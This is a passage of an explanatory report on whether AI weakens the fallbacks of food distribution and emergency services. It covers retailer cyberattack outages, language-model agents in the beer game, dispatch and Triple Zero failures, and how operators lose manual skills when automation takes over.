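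Asahi kept sales up partly by shipping a narrower range of products. Its October beer sales were over 90% of the previous year's, although Trade Magazin's *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* carried an estimate that the beer business was shipping only around 10% of its usual product lines. Adnkronos' *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (2025) reports that Asahi had resumed shipping about 80% of its drinks by value. Both figures can be right if a few best-sellers, such as Super Dry, bring in most of the revenue. Soft drinks recovered more slowly. In its food business, Asahi prioritized infant formula and baby food, according to Just Food.

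The ransomware attack on Blue Yonder on 21 November 2024 came closest to a shared failure among retailers. Blue Yonder sells software for forecasting, ordering, warehouses and transport, and GBHackers says its customers include 76 of the world's 100 largest retailers. The attack hit the computers on which Blue Yonder hosts software for some customers. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reports that Sainsbury's had its service back within five days, while Morrisons was still using backup systems. Morrisons warned its wholesale and convenience customers that availability of some products could fall to 60%, according to BeyondMachines.

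At Morrisons, the outage affected warehouse systems for fresh food but not those for frozen food or food kept at room temperature, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). Customers still had tins and frozen meals, but the outage was harder on the warehouses because fresh food is the hardest to hold in reserve.

| Outage | Duration | Sales or availability compared with normal | Reported loss |
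|---|---|---|---|
| UNFI | About ten days of severe disruption | Roughly 60 to 80% of sales | $350–400 million in sales |
| Co-op | Ten weeks or more, easing over time | Nearly 90% of food sales on average | £206 million in revenue and £80 million in profit across the group in the half-year |
| Asahi | Over six weeks of manual orders, with full logistics due after about four months | October sales: beer over 90%, soft drinks about 60%, food 70 to 80% | 10 to 40% of October sales, depending on the business |
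| Blue Yonder | Five days at Sainsbury's, longer at Morrisons | As low as 60% availability on some Morrisons lines, by its own warning | No total reported |

*The sales shares for UNFI and the Co-op are estimates from their published sales and losses.*

These companies did better than their empty shelves suggested, partly because electricity, telephones and lorries still worked and most of their competitors could serve customers who found a shelf empty. If one fault stopped the ordering systems of most large grocers, each might still manage 60% of normal sales, but customers would have nowhere to buy the other 40%.

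### AI agents in the beer game

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can place orders themselves, often with a classroom exercise called the beer game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) compares it to a flight simulator for managers. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to make. Keeping a case in stock for a week costs 50 cents, and each week's delay in supplying one costs a dollar. Deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

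In the usual version, customers buy four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This change often makes the factory's orders swing wildly, because players panic about shortages and forget the beer already on its way. Researchers call the growth in these swings from customers to the factory the bullwhip effect.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, the students' costs averaged $3,207. With GPT-5 mini, costs were $2,142 without any tuning, 33% less than the students'. The best setup, which had a spending limit and shared data on customer demand, had costs 80% below the students'. The paper's text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed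 results list it under Qwen2.5 3B. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, costs were more than twice the students'.

The 33% advantage depends on a few student teams that did very badly. The median team's cost was only $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams in the average beat the untuned GPT-5 mini. The best AI setup beat every team, but it only narrowly beat the best one.

Long and colleagues also found what they call "agent bullwhip". When they ran the same game 30 times with the same model and the same customer demand, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but the differences grew towards the factory and as the weeks passed. This happened even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents were creating the swings themselves. GPT-5 mini's costs over 25 weeks averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run. The student teams' costs varied even more.

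A simplified version of the chain shows how small errors grow. Long and colleagues calculate that the variance of orders grows at each stage by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that each company wants in stock or on order, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Now suppose customer demand never changes, but each agent typically misjudges its target stock by 10 cases. The retailer's orders vary by about 14 cases and the factory's by at least 75. In the safety-stock formula, this raises σ for companies further up the chain. AI could therefore let the shop hold less stock while making the factory need more.

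Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't make the orders noticeably steadier. The copies added redundancy but no diversity, since they all had the same weaknesses, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. A spending limit worked better, cutting Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. But the limit is hard to choose, since one tight enough to stop an excessive order could also stop a large order needed in a real emergency.

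Training the model on the whole chain's results worked best, cutting the average cost from $1,585 to $952. Training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs produced worse results than no training. This is a problem for real food supply chains, where farms, wholesalers and supermarkets are often separate businesses with good reasons not to share their costs.

*AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of inventory tests, found human-like ordering biases in most of the language models it covered. A few models overcame a bias in a simpler ordering problem but did poorly at limiting the bullwhip effect. Both studies used small or older models, and newer ones may well order more sensibly. A supermarket may also use a numerical forecast and a fixed ordering rule instead of a language model, and these give the same order whenever the data are the same. The experiments are therefore a reason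 for caution about letting language models place orders, but they provide little evidence about the forecasting software that shops already have.

### Would retailers all order the same thing?

Nobody seems to have measured whether retailers with similar forecasting tools place similar orders during a shock. The nearest evidence is *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulated a freight market where AI agents acted for companies that needed goods moved. On the first day, the agents' choices were as similar as theories of algorithmic monoculture would predict. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices. A food market might correct itself in the same way, but a shop with a day's reserve could run out before it does.

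Similar orders would make a wholesaler more likely to run out of stock. Suppose ten retailers' orders each typically differ from the wholesaler's forecast by 100 cases. If the differences are independent, they partly cancel out, and a reserve of about 520 cases would run out before only one delivery in 20. If the differences are identical, the same reserve would run out before about six deliveries in 20. A careful wholesaler would notice if its customers' orders usually moved together and would hold more stock. It would have less warning if they moved together only in emergencies.

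Store managers may help keep orders varied. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five shops in one supermarket chain, found that managers consistently changed the orders an automated system recommended. A retailer that let AI place orders without approval would lose this variation and any local knowledge behind it. But people can also all make the same mistake. *Retailer's Order Decisions under Delays* describes how retailers competing for scarce supplies inflate their orders, a habit researchers had noticed almost a century earlier.

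### The case for AI planning

AI planning could help food distribution cope better with other failures. When a flood closes a warehouse, someone has to find spare stock elsewhere, check which lorries are free and decide which shops need food most. Software with data on all the stock and every route should do this faster than people with spreadsheets. The Co-op's 350,000 redirected cases show how useful rerouting can be, though the company doesn't credit AI for it. Faster rerouting would be valuable in the many disruptions that leave the planning system working.

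The food system's reserves are also thin mostly for reasons other than AI. Lettuce and milk spoil within days or weeks, however badly a shop forecasts its sales. Warehouse space costs money, and food companies were using better information to cut stock long before language models existed. Removing AI wouldn't bring that stock back. For fresh food, a bad forecast may increase waste without leaving much more for an emergency.

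The case for extra stock is therefore strongest for foods that keep. Asahi's experience suggests that people working by hand can ship large quantities of a few products much more easily than a full range. A retailer could choose perhaps 50 basic products, such as rice, tinned beans and infant formula, and base their minimum stock on how many days it would take to start manual ordering. The AI could forecast sales of these products as usual, but it shouldn't be able to lower the minimum just because its forecasts had improved.

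## Does automated dispatch weaken the fallbacks of emergency services?

An ambulance service can't store journeys the way a shop can store a few days' worth of tinned food. Every emergency call has to go through several steps within minutes. The phone network carries it to a call centre, where a call-taker asks what has happened and decides how urgent it is (triage). A dispatcher picks a vehicle and sends the crew the address, and navigation software suggests a route. In a flood or fire, officials may also send a warning to everyone in the area.

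| Step | Typical use of AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Voice assistants take some non-emergency calls | The AI acts, but should pass emergencies to a person |
| Triage | Models transcribe or translate the call and flag signs of cardiac arrest | The AI recommends and the call-taker decides |
| Choosing a vehicle | Models forecast where calls will come from; conventional software proposes a vehicle | Usually the dispatcher |
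| Routing | Models forecast travel times and suggest a road | The crew |
| Public warning | Models translate warnings | An official writes and issues the original |

*These are common arrangements, and services differ.*

Voice assistants are the clearest example of AI that acts. By August 2025, one from the US company Aurelian was taking calls about matters such as noise and parking in more than a dozen American emergency call centres.

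Good measurements of AI's effect on response times are scarce, but a randomised trial has tested AI in triage. The trial, published by Stig Blomberg and colleagues in 2021, used a model to screen 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The software alerted dispatchers to about half of the calls the model flagged, chosen at random. Of the confirmed arrests among these calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone identified more arrests than unaided dispatchers did, 85% against 77.5%, but about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

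Without alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged but only 77.5% of arrests overall, so they must have done much worse on the ones that the model missed. Dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same calls, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict, so a human listener is a useful check on the model but not an independent one.

AI can replace a fallback even when it makes no errors, as happened with public weather warnings in the US. In 2023, the National Weather Service began using AI to translate its warnings because manual translation took too much work. When its contract with the supplier lapsed in April 2025, the service stopped issuing translations for several weeks. The model still worked, but the service no longer had a manual process to return to.

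### A neighbouring call centre on the same cloud

If a call centre floods or loses power, a neighbouring centre can often take its calls. This works well for local trouble, but it may not help if the failure is at a supplier both centres use.

In April 2014, a fault at a call-routing site in Colorado run by the company Intrado stopped emergency calls from reaching 81 call centres in seven US states for up to six hours. The US telecoms regulator found that more than 6,600 calls had failed. The fault occurred when a counter in the site's non-AI software reached a preset limit. Intrado had a second routing site in Miami, but the fault didn't trigger the automatic switch to it. All of Washington State lost emergency calls, so a call centre there couldn't have passed its calls to the next county.

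Moving to a supplier's cloud can make each centre more reliable but also make neighbouring centres fail together more often. Suppose two neighbouring centres run their own servers, and the first fails ten times in ten years. One of those failures has a cause that also stops the neighbour, so β, the share of failures that stop both, is 0.1. Both centres then move to the same cloud. Over the next ten years the first fails only four times, but three of those failures are the supplier's and stop both centres, so β rises to 0.75. The first centre's records would show 60% fewer failures, but callers would have been unable to reach either centre three times instead of once.

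Neighbouring dispatch centres can be hit by the same storm even if they use different suppliers. A centre would do better to have a partner that uses another supplier and is far enough away to have different weather. The partner's staff would know the streets less well and would need a way to contact the local ambulances.

| Fallback | When it helps | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring centre | One building floods or loses power | A shared supplier, or a storm that overloads both |
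| Paper cards | Dispatch software fails | Calls that never arrive |
| Voice radio | Phones or data links fail | Voice and data sharing the same channels, or masts losing power |
| Spare server | A machine breaks | The same software fault, or an automatic switch that doesn't work |

*The assessments are interpretations.*

The CrowdStrike update, for instance, crashed both the main and spare computers at some emergency call centres. Three other failures, none involving an AI model, show in more detail what can defeat a fallback. They came from dispatch software, network maintenance and a cyberattack.

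### London's untested spare server

In 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced software meant to choose most vehicles without human help. For months, staff used only part of the system. Call-takers typed in calls, printers made paper copies, and dispatchers could override the computer's choice. On 26 October, managers took away the paper, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the vehicles that the computer proposed, according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

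The software needed almost perfect information about each ambulance's location and availability. It didn't get this because radio coverage had black spots, crews sometimes pressed the wrong buttons, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Staff had previously used paper records to correct such errors. Without those records, the computer lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to one patient or chose one that was too far away, and error messages scrolled off the screen before anyone could deal with them. At the worst point on 26 October, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer.

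The computer chose vehicles badly and staff could not correct its choices, because both now depended on the same bad data. Voice radio could have helped, but the channels were prone to congestion and managers had asked crews to use it as little as possible. Limiting voice contact let more data messages through but left wrong choices uncorrected.

On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to the partly manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the system froze because it had run out of memory. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out an ambulance.

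The spare server didn't take over. The supplier had designed the switchover for the completely paperless system, and nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were now using. Bringing back paper as a fallback had therefore made the spare server less dependable. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they hadn't lost any, then sent out ambulances by voice and telephone from paper records. They had few calls at that hour, so the disruption was small.

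The harm caused by the failures is uncertain. *Safety failure*, a page on a University of Cambridge website, says people believed that about 20 patients had died as a result. The inquiry team pointed out that no coroner's court had attributed a death to a late ambulance. The delays may still have caused deaths, but the lack of such a finding is a good reason not to repeat the figure of 20 as fact.

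The inquiry team still wanted computer dispatch, and everyone it spoke to agreed that the paper system was inefficient. It recommended introducing a new system in stages, with "fully tested levels of back-up", and expected this to take up to four years. It said the software should only assist the people choosing vehicles until the information about those vehicles was virtually perfect. The government later announced a further £14.8 million for the service in 1994–95 (Hansard, 1994).

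### Emergency calls stuck on a failed network

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus began a routine network upgrade. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and that Nokia had chosen a method that shut down equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but many calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed.

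The Optus failure lasted over 14 hours and affected people in four states and territories. It may have affected 605 emergency calls, and 455 apparently never connected, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. Optus linked two deaths to the outage, and coroners are still investigating. Once Optus realised what was wrong, it fixed the fault within minutes, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*.

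Faster detection would therefore have prevented most of the harm, but the failed calls were a small part of the national total. Triple Zero answered 11.7 million calls in 2025, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). That is an average of nearly 19,000 every 14 hours, so 455 missing calls would have lowered the total by about 2.4%. To detect the drop, an alarm would have had to track emergency calls from Optus phones in the affected areas.

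When a phone's own network can't carry an emergency call, the phone is supposed to fall back on any other network in range, a process called camp-on. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that this worked for 66 callers during the outage, but not for most. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, found that many calls could take 40 to 60 seconds to switch networks. Callers heard only silence during that time, and many probably hung up.

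The other networks were working, but whether an emergency call could reach them depended partly on a timer in the failed network, which controlled how long the call kept trying to connect. According to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, other networks set this timer to between 150 and 600 seconds, but Optus had chosen 10 so that calls from one Google phone could retry sooner. Optus has since changed it to 600. In laboratory tests with the 10-second setting, Apple and Samsung phones sometimes took 40 to 60 seconds to connect, though the tests don't show how much of that delay the timer caused.

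Phones can also have faults that appear only when the phone has to use a fallback network, so a customer could use one for years without noticing. After one emergency call failed on 24 September 2025 because of outdated phone software, checks found that some older Samsung phones might not reach Triple Zero if Vodafone's was the only network available. The Department of Infrastructure says a software update couldn't fix about 49,000 of them, so phone companies would have to block them.

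Australian rules have required "tower wilting" since 1 November 2025, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement*. A mobile tower that has lost its connection must stop offering service, so that phones look for another network. The government made this rule in April, before the Optus outage. It has since set up a division to oversee Triple Zero and begun testing phones with the University of Technology Sydney, according to the department's *Triple Zero Custodian Progress Report* (2026).

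Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. The telecoms regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken the company to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. Subsidiaries of Singtel Optus had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over a 2023 outage, so fines alone don't seem to have been enough.

An Australian Senate inquiry wants customers to be able to use another company's network whenever their own is down. A temporary version for disasters was due to start on 1 October 2026, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. Telstra, the largest network, objects to a permanent scheme because customers from a failed network could overload its own. Such a cascading failure is a reasonable worry for ordinary calls and data, but it is a weak objection to carrying emergency calls, which average only about 32,000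 a day in Australia.

On 8 July 2026, Telstra's network failed nationwide after staff worked on a server that synchronises parts of the network. They were responding to a backup power fault, according to Davis (2026) in *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards*. The outage disrupted Triple Zero, transport and payments (ACCAN, *Telstra outage highlights why reliability must be uplifted*, 2026). Australia depends on Telstra for the centres that first answer Triple Zero calls as well as for its mobile network.

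### One supplier for local warnings

Many American counties and cities lost CodeRED, a service they used to send residents warnings by phone, after a cyberattack on 10 November 2025. Its owner, Crisis24, permanently shut down the damaged platform, and dozens of agencies were without it for about two weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that local governments in 15 states told residents about the attack.

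The federal warning network, IPAWS, should have been a good fallback for these agencies because it can send a message to mobile phones in a chosen area without requiring residents to sign up. But officials write IPAWS messages in commercial software, as *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explains, and some used CodeRED for this too. FEMA suspended the digital certificates that connected CodeRED to IPAWS. In Nebraska, the Stanton County Emergency Management Agency told residents that it couldn't send its own phone alerts through either CodeRED or IPAWS (*Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable*, 2025).

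FEMA's decision was sensible, because an attacker with access to CodeRED might have been able to send false evacuation orders. But the decision disabled the fallback while the main service was down, even though IPAWS itself still worked. A government that suspended an AI model for security reasons could likewise disable both a service and its fallback.

The effects differed from place to place. Stanton County fell back on sirens, local media and social media, and federal weather warnings still reached phones. According to Muller's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), Beltrami County in Minnesota could ask the state to send phone alerts, which was slower, but had no way to make automated warning calls. Kerr County in Texas could rely on IPAWS, as KSAT's *CodeRED experiencing cyber incident resulting in service outage* (2025) reports. Fort Worth said in its *Emergency Management & Communications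 Alert* (2025) that backup procedures would keep its phone alerts working. An agency with a second approved program for writing IPAWS messages could presumably keep using the federal system.

The documented harms were stolen personal data, including passwords, and weeks of weaker local warnings. Crisis24 moved customers to a new platform it was already building, but it restored their data from a copy dated 31 March, so some accounts were missing. Some customers ended their contracts. Stanton County, which had received CodeRED free through the state, began talking to two other suppliers. Changing supplier won't help much if a county again uses one program for both local warnings and IPAWS.

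### When calls surge

A disaster often causes both a surge, when people make more calls than the staff can answer, and an outage, when the system can't handle its usual number. A storm that injures people, for example, also cuts power and phone lines.

An outage can also create a surge by itself. Managers in London said that 26 and 27 October 1992 were unusually busy, but the service carried fewer patients than on an average day that month. The extra calls came mostly from people reporting the same incident again or asking where their ambulance was. If each call leads on average to r more calls, the total becomes

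original calls ÷ (1 − r)

so an r of 0.2 adds a quarter to the calls and an r of 0.5 doubles them.

AI could help emergency services by answering many callers at once, recognising when 50 of them are reporting the same fire, and telling relatives when an ambulance will arrive. But it would need correct data. In London in 1992, an AI assistant would have had the same wrong vehicle positions as the dispatchers, and might have told callers to expect ambulances that weren't coming.

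How much AI helps also depends on what the centre does with its staff. Suppose a centre normally gets 60 calls an hour and 180 in a storm. Each call-taker can handle 12 calls an hour, and AI can handle half of all calls without a person.

| Staffing | Left waiting after one storm hour, AI working | Left waiting after one storm hour, AI down |
|---|---|---|
| Ten call-takers, no AI | 60 | 60 |
| Ten call-takers with AI | 0 | 60 |
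| Five call-takers with AI | 30 | 120 |

*The figures are illustrative and leave out repeat calls.*

The AI is a pure gain if the centre keeps all ten people. With five, the centre still does better in a storm than it did without AI, as long as the AI works. Judged only by the average number of people waiting, the smaller team does better unless the AI fails in more than a third of storms. That is an argument for cutting staff, but the average treats one night with 120 people waiting as no worse than four nights with 30. The longer queue would also lead to more repeat calls. The AI may also be more likely to fail in a storm than on an ordinary day, because it needs power and a network, and its supplier may have to serve many flooded towns at once.

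Calling in other ambulance services works less well on a busy night. London's dispatch system failed again in the early hours of New Year's Day 2017, and staff worked on paper for nearly five hours. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) says the service's contingency plans often involve other ambulance services, which are also busy on New Year's Eve.

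Many American call centres can't fill all their jobs, so AI may be doing work that nobody was available to do. A centre that does plan to cut staff could first work out how many people it needs on an ordinary day with the AI switched off. In the example, five people could answer 60 calls an hour only by working without a pause, and the queue would keep growing because calls arrive unevenly. With eight people, the standard formula for call-centre queues gives an average wait of about 17 seconds. Eight people could also just keep up with the storm while the AI worked, but if it failed, 84 callers would be waiting after the first hour.

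## Can people still run these systems without the AI?

Eight call-takers can run an emergency call centre without AI only if they still know how to do the whole job. People who take over when the AI stops have a failure rate, like any other backup.

As an illustration, suppose a water company's control software fails ten times a year. Its operators get plenty of practice and fail to take over in time in only 2% of cases, so customers lose their water about once every five years. An AI controller then cuts the failures to two a year, but the operators, now out of practice, fail to take over in time in 15% of cases. Customers lose their water about once every three years, even though the controller fails a fifth as often as the old software. With the AI controller, outages would be as frequent as before if operators failed to take over in 10% of cases.

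### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people tend to find it harder to take over from automation as it gets better. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft with conventional automation, but her reasoning does not depend on how the software works.

Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. Much of that work is watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. People can't pay close attention to a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm to alert them. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks, and nobody at FirstEnergy did in 2003. Good automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

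Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. After only watching for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom lessons without practice don't replace that knowledge.

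An operator who takes over suddenly also has to work out what the plant is doing. In manually run plants, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Something is probably also wrong with the plant, so an operator whose skills have declined has to do a job that needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge feared that early automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would never learn those skills. Manual takeover could therefore work well for years after a utility adopts AI, then stop working when the older staff retire. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

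### Switching the AI off and carrying on

An override lets a person stop the AI from acting. A fallback keeps the service going afterwards, which takes much more than a switch.

| What staff need to carry on | How AI use can remove it |
|---|---|
| Skill | The AI does the task every day and staff stop practising |
| Enough people | The employer cuts the jobs that the AI made unnecessary |
| Information from another source | The only screen shows what the AI has filtered or estimated |
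| Procedures that don't assume the AI | Instructions begin with the AI's forecast or list of priorities |
| Manual controls | New equipment accepts only commands from software |

*The assessments are interpretations.*

Ukrainian crews had all of these in 2015, when they closed their breakers by hand. London's dispatchers could override the computer in 1992, but they were much less able to correct it after managers took away their paper records.

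Staff also need time. They can take over without an interruption only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time the service can run unattended

If a water company's staff need 10 minutes to notice a failure, 20 to understand it and 30 to drive out and start the pumps by hand, they take an hour to restore pumping. A town with six hours of water in its tower would still have water throughout, but a town that pumps straight into the mains would run dry. If an AI model saves money by keeping less water in the tower, staff have less time to take over, even if they are as skilled as ever.

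### Doctors who got used to AI

Colonoscopy provides a direct test of how people work without an AI tool they are used to. The AI only marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

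This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. For example, the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

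The doctors had also kept practising without the AI. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, and nearly half of the later examinations in the study took place without it. Such experienced doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten so much in three months. They may instead have got used to letting the AI guide their eyes. Zhou cites an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. If habit is the problem, occasional practice without the AI may not fix it.

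A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

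Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, staff might recover their skills by the third month of an outage, but on the first day they would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial was also less likely to detect a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and the trial didn't count growths under 5 millimetres.

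*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. Some evidence also points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, though the study included only six doctors.

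Even if the loss is real, the AI may still be worth having. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that gained 8 points on days with the AI and lost 6 on days without it would have a higher average detection rate than before if the AI worked on more than about 43% of days. This kind of averaging works less well for power grids and ambulance services, because one failed manual takeover can do far more harm than the AI does good on an ordinary day.

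### What pilots keep and lose

Airlines have a longer record, though with conventional automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised.

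The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. All of them had trained to navigate by radio beacon, but none had kept in practice. When they had to navigate this way instead of with the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced instrument faults, which the pilots often struggled to recognise.

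Flying with partial automation could be harder than flying with less help. After an abandoned landing, pilots who steered by hand but left the automatic throttle and steering guidance on strayed from their assigned speed 12 times out of 32, compared with twice out of 32 when they flew without the guidance. A control room that expects to lose its AI but keep its older software should therefore practise using that software without the AI.

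Pilots thought about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew with the least help. How often their minds wandered was related to how well they did on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these thinking skills if they stay involved in supervising the automation. An operator who works out an answer before looking at the AI's would probably keep more skill than one who only clicks "approve".

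Past experience doesn't seem to protect people much from losing manual skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a test in which 126 randomly selected pilots each flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots make fewer flights, so the test can't show how much of the difference comes from automation.

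People can also misjudge their own skill. The Flight Safety Foundation reports on 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They thought they were still highly skilled, but their flying was below the US standard for an airline pilot's certificate on all five. Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* lists too little manual flying among the causes of several incidents and accidents.

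None of these studies tested grid controllers or ambulance dispatchers, so their percentages can't serve as estimates for infrastructure. But controllers and dispatchers spend most of their time tracking a changing situation, planning the next step and noticing when something is wrong. This work is closer to the pilots' navigation than to their handling of the controls, so the weaker navigation results are probably more relevant.

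### When everyone loses the same skill

If people lost skills at random, their colleagues could usually cover for them. If three operators on a shift each missed a certain kind of fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. If they had all relied on the same tool to find that fault, each might miss it half the time, and all three would miss it once in eight times. Calling a neighbouring control room wouldn't help much if its staff used the same tool.

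The colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence on whether people lose skill together. Most of the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas after the AI was introduced, as would be expected if the decline had a common cause. In Norway, detection fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

Staffing cuts can create a shared weakness even if nobody's skills fade. For example, a power company, a food wholesaler and an ambulance service might each plan to bring in 40 extra people if their AI fails, in a region with only 60 suitable people, mostly retired staff and contractors. Each plan would work on its own and pass an audit. But if one cloud failure stops all three AI systems, the employers will need 120 people and can find only half of them. The pool will also shrink over the years if all three stop hiring people to do the work by hand.

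### What the agencies ask of operators

In December 2025 guidance, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and their partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI has missed.

The agencies want operators to keep staff able to do the work themselves, and to train them to check the AI against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. The advice on checking is especially good, because checking exercises the staff's skills and gives them information that doesn't come from the AI. The agencies also want people involved in important decisions. They urge particular caution when AI acts directly on equipment, since trouble can escalate before anyone notices.

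The agencies ask operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they return to a system without AI. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Supplier contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and operators should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies don't say how often staff should practise without AI, how many trained people an operator needs or how long manual operation must last. They also expect human oversight to keep people trained, but the pilot study supports this only if the overseers stay mentally involved. Teaching staff about AI isn't enough by itself. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

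### Practising with the AI off

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Some operators would probably welcome this. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

Practising on the live system means giving up the AI's benefits for a while. If a colonoscopy clinic switched its AI off one day in ten, it would lose about 0.8 of the 8 percentage points that the AI adds. If the AI otherwise failed one day in 100, and the practice completely prevented a 6-point loss of skill, the clinic would gain back only 0.06 points, so it would do better to skip the practice. A grid operator might reach the opposite conclusion, because a blackout could follow if its staff failed to take over from the AI.

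A simulator avoids this cost. Casner and colleagues' experiment, in effect a drill, took about five hours per pilot. Two such sessions a year for 30 control-room operators would take 300 hours, or about 0.6% of their working time if each works 1,700 hours a year. The company would also have to pay for the simulator. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving rather than fixed responses to particular faults.

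The experiment also suggests that drills would be more realistic if they sometimes left the AI running in the simulator but gave it wrong data. If everyone knows that the AI will be switched off at ten o'clock, nobody has to notice that it has failed, and noticing was the slow part of the Optus outage.

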